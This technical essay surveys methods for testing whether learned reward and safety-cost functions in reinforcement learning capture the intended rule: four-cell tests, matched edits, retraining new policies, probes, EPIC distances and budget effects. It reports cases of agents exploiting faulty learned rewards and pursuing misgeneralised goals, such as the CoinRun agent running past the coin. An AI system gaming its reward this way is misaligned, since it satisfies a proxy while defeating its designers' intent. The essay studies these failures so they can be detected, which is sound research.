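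In the reaching task, fast rotation was slightly more common in high-reward states, and the new policy learned to spin the arm. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved that policy. The same fix did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading signal came from the spoon's position, which the true reward also depends on. Leaving a robot's speed out of a transferred cost, as in the Doggo experiment, therefore removes only some of the possible misleading signals.

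Reward learning also failed when the reward model lacked information. In the feeding task, success fell from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent when the reward model could not observe the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time without observing the food, so the drop came from the reward model's failure to learn what the task was.

The simulated cheetah was an exception. With 7,140 comparisons or more, its learned reward roughly matched the true reward. That true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. Most benchmarks for learned costs are just as simple, so success on them is weak evidence about rules that combine several facts.

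*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error "reward confusion". *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) explains it theoretically, proving that a sufficiently low test error guarantees a good policy, but that for any fixed error above zero, some realistic data distributions still allow a very bad one. An accuracy of 97 per cent therefore guarantees little unless one also knows which states the new policy will visit.

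### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but usually ran past the coin to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation to distinguish it from a loss of ability.

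They also examined the critic, which estimates future reward. In a four-cell test like the one with lava, they used 950 images from different stages of the levels to compare its estimates with and without a visible coin. The end of the level raised the estimate, but the coin made no discernible difference.

The policy and the critic had learned different things, so the agent's behaviour was a poor guide to the critic's value estimates. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just in front of the end wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

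If lava and red walls always coincide in training, the policy may learn to avoid red walls even if the learned cost correctly penalises lava. Testers therefore have to run the four-cell test on the cost and then on the policy.

### Changing one fact at a time

The simplest way to fill the missing cells is to edit a recorded run. A tester can repaint the wall grey and change nothing else, then restore the wall and replace the lava with ordinary floor. For the lava rule, only the second edit should change the cost much.

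Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, used such edits on a small grid where an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. The agent hides the goal when it covers it. The reward function they trained on an expert's transitions appeared to output 1 whenever no goal was visible. To check this, they removed the goal, and the output was close to 1 although the agent had reached nothing. When they placed two goals on the grid, the output was close to 0 even when the agent reached one of them.

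The test found a real error that did little harm. On a grid with two goals, policies trained on the faulty reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one. Michaud and colleagues point out that the error would matter if the grid contained an object that deleted the goals, because the faulty reward would lead the agent to it. A failed matched test therefore shows that the function is wrong somewhere, but only further tests can show whether a policy would exploit the error.

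Matched tests cover only the facts that someone thought to vary. Some edits also produce unrealistic runs. If a wall blocked the direct route, deleting it leaves a recorded detour that no sensible agent would take, and a model could react to the detour instead of the missing wall. Rerunning the agent on the edited map is better in that case, although the new run will differ from the original in more than one respect.

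### The same violation by another agent

An agent's habits can create correlations, so features that predict reward on its usual trajectories can stop predicting it elsewhere. Suau (2025) studies this "policy confounding" in *Breaking Habits*. It arises because a policy influences both what the agent observes now and what it observes later. Suau found that agents trained with the advantage function, which scores an action relative to what is normal in that state, performed better outside their usual trajectories.

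Suppose a model learns a cost from violations by an agent that always approached lava slowly from the left. The model might assign the cost to slow movement to the right instead of to contact with the lava. A second agent that enters the lava quickly from above should receive the same cost if the rule concerns only contact. If it receives a much lower cost, the model has learned something about the first agent's approach.

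However, both agents will still pass the red wall beside every pool, so this test cannot show whether the learned cost relies on a pattern in the map. Changing the robot's body may also change whether a violation occurs, since a wide robot might touch lava where a narrow one would not. The tester must then check whether each run actually breaks the rule instead of copying the old label.

### Holding out rules and combinations

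Random splits like TTCT's don't test new rules. A stricter test holds out one rule or combination, as with the missing lava-and-grass sentence. Here, training could include lava with red walls and water with red or grey walls, but leave out lava with grey walls. A model that has only memorised familiar scenes may get that combination wrong.

The training data must determine the right answer to the held-out case. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 cases. Training had not indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so the result shows that the agent preferred colour, and whether that preference is an error depends on what the designer intended.

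A held-out case can also be too difficult for reasons unrelated to the rule. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore reports an agent's capabilities along with its preferences. It uses a small maze without dead ends, where even an agent that acts at random usually reaches some object before time runs out. The equivalent check for a learned cost is whether the model can recognise lava in the new scenes.

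Even a strict split leaves some regularities that the training and test maps share. If one program generated all the maps, lava might always fill at least three adjacent squares. A model that reacts only to large patches would then pass the test on every held-out combination but fail to detect lava that fills only one square.

### Training a new policy against the frozen cost

Training a new policy favours behaviour that earns reward at a low predicted cost, which can expose errors in those predictions that no tester would have thought to test for.

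Good behaviour by the policy trained alongside a learned function is not enough to show that the function captures a rule's meaning. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) learned a reward for a maze task using AIRL, which trains a reward and a policy together on demonstrations. The policy trained alongside the reward had an average return of −5.4, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. But a new policy trained on the finished learned reward had a return of −27.3.

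*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studied such relearning failures with the simulated cheetah. The researchers varied how long the first policy trained while the reward was being learned, with the number of labelled comparisons fixed. Longer training improved the first policy, but new policies trained on the frozen reward did worse. The researchers suggest that a better first policy mostly supplies examples of good behaviour, which leaves the reward unreliable for a policy that has just started training.

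McKinney and colleagues found a related problem in a grid with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The first policies rarely left the inner room, so the labels hardly constrained the learned reward outside it, and some networks assigned very high values there. Some new policies trained on the learned reward then earned almost none of the true reward. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the first.

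Similarly, a learned cost function may predict costs that are too low in unvisited areas. Averaging several networks may help there too. However, McKinney and colleagues normalised each network's output before averaging, which is harmless for a reward but would make a cost no longer comparable with its budget.

The length of training also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies on corrected, frozen rewards in simulations of traffic, blood glucose and a pandemic. The policies were close to optimal in all three, but in the glucose task they deteriorated when training lasted much longer than during the correction. The paper recommends keeping the training length the same, but for a safety test it makes more sense to also train for longer, because a later user may do so.

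Retraining tests a learned cost only in the environments used for retraining. On the original maps, a policy trained against the wall cost would never touch lava. In a more general example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A under either ranking, so the mistake appears only when A is out of reach.

### Probing the representation and then changing it

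A tester can also use a probe to look for the relevant facts inside the model. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact, such as whether the agent has touched lava, from the model's internal vector. If the probe succeeds, the vector contains the information, but the cost may not use it. For instance, AnySafe's unprojected latent states contained the car's position but were a poor measure of how close it was to the forbidden place.

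The tester therefore next changes the vector and recomputes the cost. Suppose a run with both lava and a red wall has a predicted cost of 0.95. If the tester replaces the part of the vector that encodes lava with its value from a run without lava, the cost falls to 0.90. If the tester instead replaces the part that encodes the wall, the cost falls to 0.10, so this model's prediction depends mainly on the wall.

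Both steps require data in which lava and wall occur separately. A probe trained on the original maps has the same ambiguity as the cost, so a "lava probe" might detect walls instead. The model may also encode the two features in the same part of the vector, since training never required it to separate them. An edited vector may be unlike any that the model produces for a real run, and the resulting cost would then be weak evidence about normal operation.

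Michaud and colleagues followed a similar order, but worked with inputs instead of internal vectors. They used saliency maps, which show how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, to form a hypothesis about what a reward function used, then edited inputs to test it. In the Atari game Seaquest, the most salient region was the score display, which changes as soon as the player earns a point. When they removed the display, the predicted rewards became much noisier. This misleading feature was part of the game, and nobody had planted it.

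### EPIC: a distance between reward functions

In a benchmark, the true reward is known, so researchers can compare the learned reward with it directly. The comparison should ignore differences that do not affect which policy is best, such as doubling every reward. Potential-based shaping is another such difference. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state. Over an infinite discounted run, the added terms sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state.

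Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore both. It first converts each reward function $R$ into a standard form:

$$R^{*}(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are randomly drawn states and actions. Shaping that raises the first term through $\Phi(s')$ lowers the average of $\gamma R(s',A,S')$ by the same amount, so it has no effect on $R^{*}$. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution:

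$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}} .$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

The distance between the lava and wall models depends heavily on the choice of coverage. Without the standardising step, their correlation is 1 and their distance is 0 on the original data. The distance is 0.14 on the test set of 1,000 runs with 20 unfamiliar ones, and 0.71 with equal numbers of all four kinds of run.

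Gleave and colleagues tested the distance in a maze. They learned rewards in one version of the maze, then trained policies on those rewards in a version with the wall moved. They also wrote a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except for a large false reward in a rarely visited spot.

| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | Return in the new maze |
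|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.0 |
| Learned by AIRL | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −22.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −29.1 |

A policy trained on the true reward had a return of −6.6 in the new maze. EPIC predicted well which of the three learned rewards would train good policies. Mirage looked nearly perfect under random or expert coverage, and only the mixture of the two showed that it was not. Tien and colleagues observed a similar reversal when comparing a larger reward network with a smaller one. The larger network was closer to the true reward on the training data (0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the states that new policies visited (0.707 against 0.598).

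Later work identifies other weaknesses. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that the standardising step evaluates a learned reward on transitions outside its training data, where the reward's values are unreliable. A distance is "sound" if a small distance guarantees a small loss relative to the range of returns possible in the environment, and *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of this type is sound.

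### Why costs need a different comparison

A distance that ignores scale is unsuitable for a cost with a fixed budget. If a policy's total cost is 20 and the budget is 25, doubling the cost function makes the policy unacceptable, although the EPIC distance between the two functions is zero. Shaping also matters. If the new cost is $\lambda C + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, with $\lambda > 0$, the same policies remain acceptable over an endless run only if the budget $b$ becomes

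$$b' = \lambda b - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)] .$$

With $\lambda = 2$, a budget of 25 and an average starting potential of 5, the new budget is 45. If the robots later start from places with an average potential of 8, the new budget must be 42. If it stays at 45, a policy can be safe under one of two equivalent costs and unsafe under the other, even though only the starting positions have changed.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) points out that even a correct ranking of all runs is not enough. Suppose nine runs in ten have a true cost of 10 and the other has a cost of 200. The average is 29, which exceeds a limit of 25. If a learned cost assigns 60 to the bad run and 10 to the others, the average is 15 and the policy appears safe. The ranking is unchanged, and the correlation between the true and learned totals is exactly 1.

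Li and colleagues argue that this kind of underestimate is likely when a model learns costs from comparisons. One accident often leads to others, so true costs include a few very large totals, whereas the usual comparison model tends to produce a more symmetric spread. Their method also uses labels that mark each run as safe or unsafe, and fixes the learned limit at 0. For an unsafe run with estimated cost $\hat C$, the loss is

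$$-\log \sigma(\hat C - \delta),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The margin $\delta$ pushes the estimate well above the limit. If $\hat C$ is 1, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 1.31 with a margin of 2. Li and colleagues prove that the margin makes large estimated costs more common. That corrects in the safe direction, but it does not guarantee the right average, and a margin that is too large would make the policy overcautious.

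A correlation is misleading in a different way when a rule has a budget of zero. If costs cannot be negative, a policy is acceptable only if it never reaches a state that has any cost. Reducing the cost of lava from 1 to 0.001 therefore changes nothing in principle. Adding 0.001 to the cost of every state leaves no acceptable policy, but neither change affects the EPIC distance.

A related problem arises when the budget changes, because rewards that lead to the same behaviour under one limit can lead to different behaviour under another. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the reverse case, where the constraint is known and the reward is not. In their simplest example, one action has a reward 2 higher than the other, but the rule allows it at most 75 per cent of the time. The expert also gets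 a bonus for randomness, so it would choose this action 88 per cent of the time without the rule, and chooses it 75 per cent of the time with the rule. Any difference in reward above about 1.1 would lead to the same behaviour under this limit. If the limit rises to 90 per cent, the expert would choose the action 75 per cent of the time for a difference of 1.1, 88 per cent for a difference of 2 and 90 per cent for a difference of 3.

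They prove that generalising to arbitrary budgets and slightly different dynamics requires knowing the reward exactly, apart from an added constant. Knowing it up to shaping is not enough. Their rewards depend only on the state and action, so which changes to the reward count as shaping depends on the dynamics.

EPIC can still help check whether a learned cost responds to the right features, provided the coverage distribution includes all four cells. To check safety, researchers should also take a varied set of policies and compare which meet the true budget with which meet the learned budget. They should count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected policies separately, and repeat the comparison for every budget and starting distribution they intend to use.

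### Can finite data settle what a rule means?

A general objection to all these tests is that they cannot rule out every alternative rule. Suppose a model passes the four-cell test on thousands of maps. The results fit the rule "never touch lava", but they also fit "never touch lava, except on one particular square" if no run touched lava on that square. However many runs the tester adds, some case remains untested, and another rule could differ only in that case.

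Demonstrations leave the same ambiguity, and *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the whole set of costs that would explain an expert's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues draw on an older distinction between two sources of this ambiguity. Some functions differ only in ways that never affect which policy is better, such as their scale. Others would lead to different behaviour in situations that have not yet occurred, and testing in new environments can distinguish them.

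A little variety in training can be enough to make an agent rely less on an object's usual location. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent ran past it far less often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), training with coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. But the amount of variety needed depends on the task. In a maze with cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on its location.

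The choice of training cases also matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the wrong goal in it leads to clearly worse results. In a game where keys open chests and only chests earn reward, levels with 3 keys and 10 chests hardly distinguish collecting keys from opening chests, while levels with 10 keys and 3 chests usually do. Training that concentrated on levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible result was more robust than training on randomly selected levels, though not perfectly so.

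Unlabelled data can help find the distinguishing cases. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on levels with the coin at the end, then on levels with the coin elsewhere but no reward information, and learned to pursue the coin. Similarly, recordings from a new site could show red walls without lava, and a supervisor could then label a few of those runs.

Changing the dynamics can narrow the candidates too. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that observing two experts under different dynamics rules out any reward that doesn't fit both. If the dynamics differ in the right way, the two experts' behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. With a similar aim, Qadri and colleagues propose intersecting constraints learned under different dynamics.

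How well tests can identify a rule depends on which rules count as candidates. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 candidate features is the rule, and each is present or absent at random in every test run. A wrong feature matches the correct verdict about half the time, so after 20 runs the chance that any wrong feature still fits is about one in a thousand. But if the rule can combine ten yes-or-no features in any way, there are 1,024 possible situations, and after tests of 1,000 of them, almost 17 million rules still fit.

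The reply is therefore convincing against specific alternatives, such as the red wall, the agent's route or the corner of the map. It is weaker against rules with arbitrary exceptions, which we can exclude only by preferring simpler rules. That preference is often reasonable, but the learning algorithm may have a different bias, as with the agent that followed colour rather than shape.

Random testing can at least put an upper bound on how common the exceptions are. If a cost classifies 300 independent runs correctly, its error rate on runs of that kind is below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This bound no longer applies once a policy trains against the cost, because the policy may learn to reach the states where the cost is wrong. Testers should therefore add the errors that new policies find to the training data and train further policies against the corrected cost. If a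 cost holds up through several such rounds on maps with varied walls, routes and lava patches, there is good evidence that it works on maps of that kind, but no evidence about a material that none of the maps contained.
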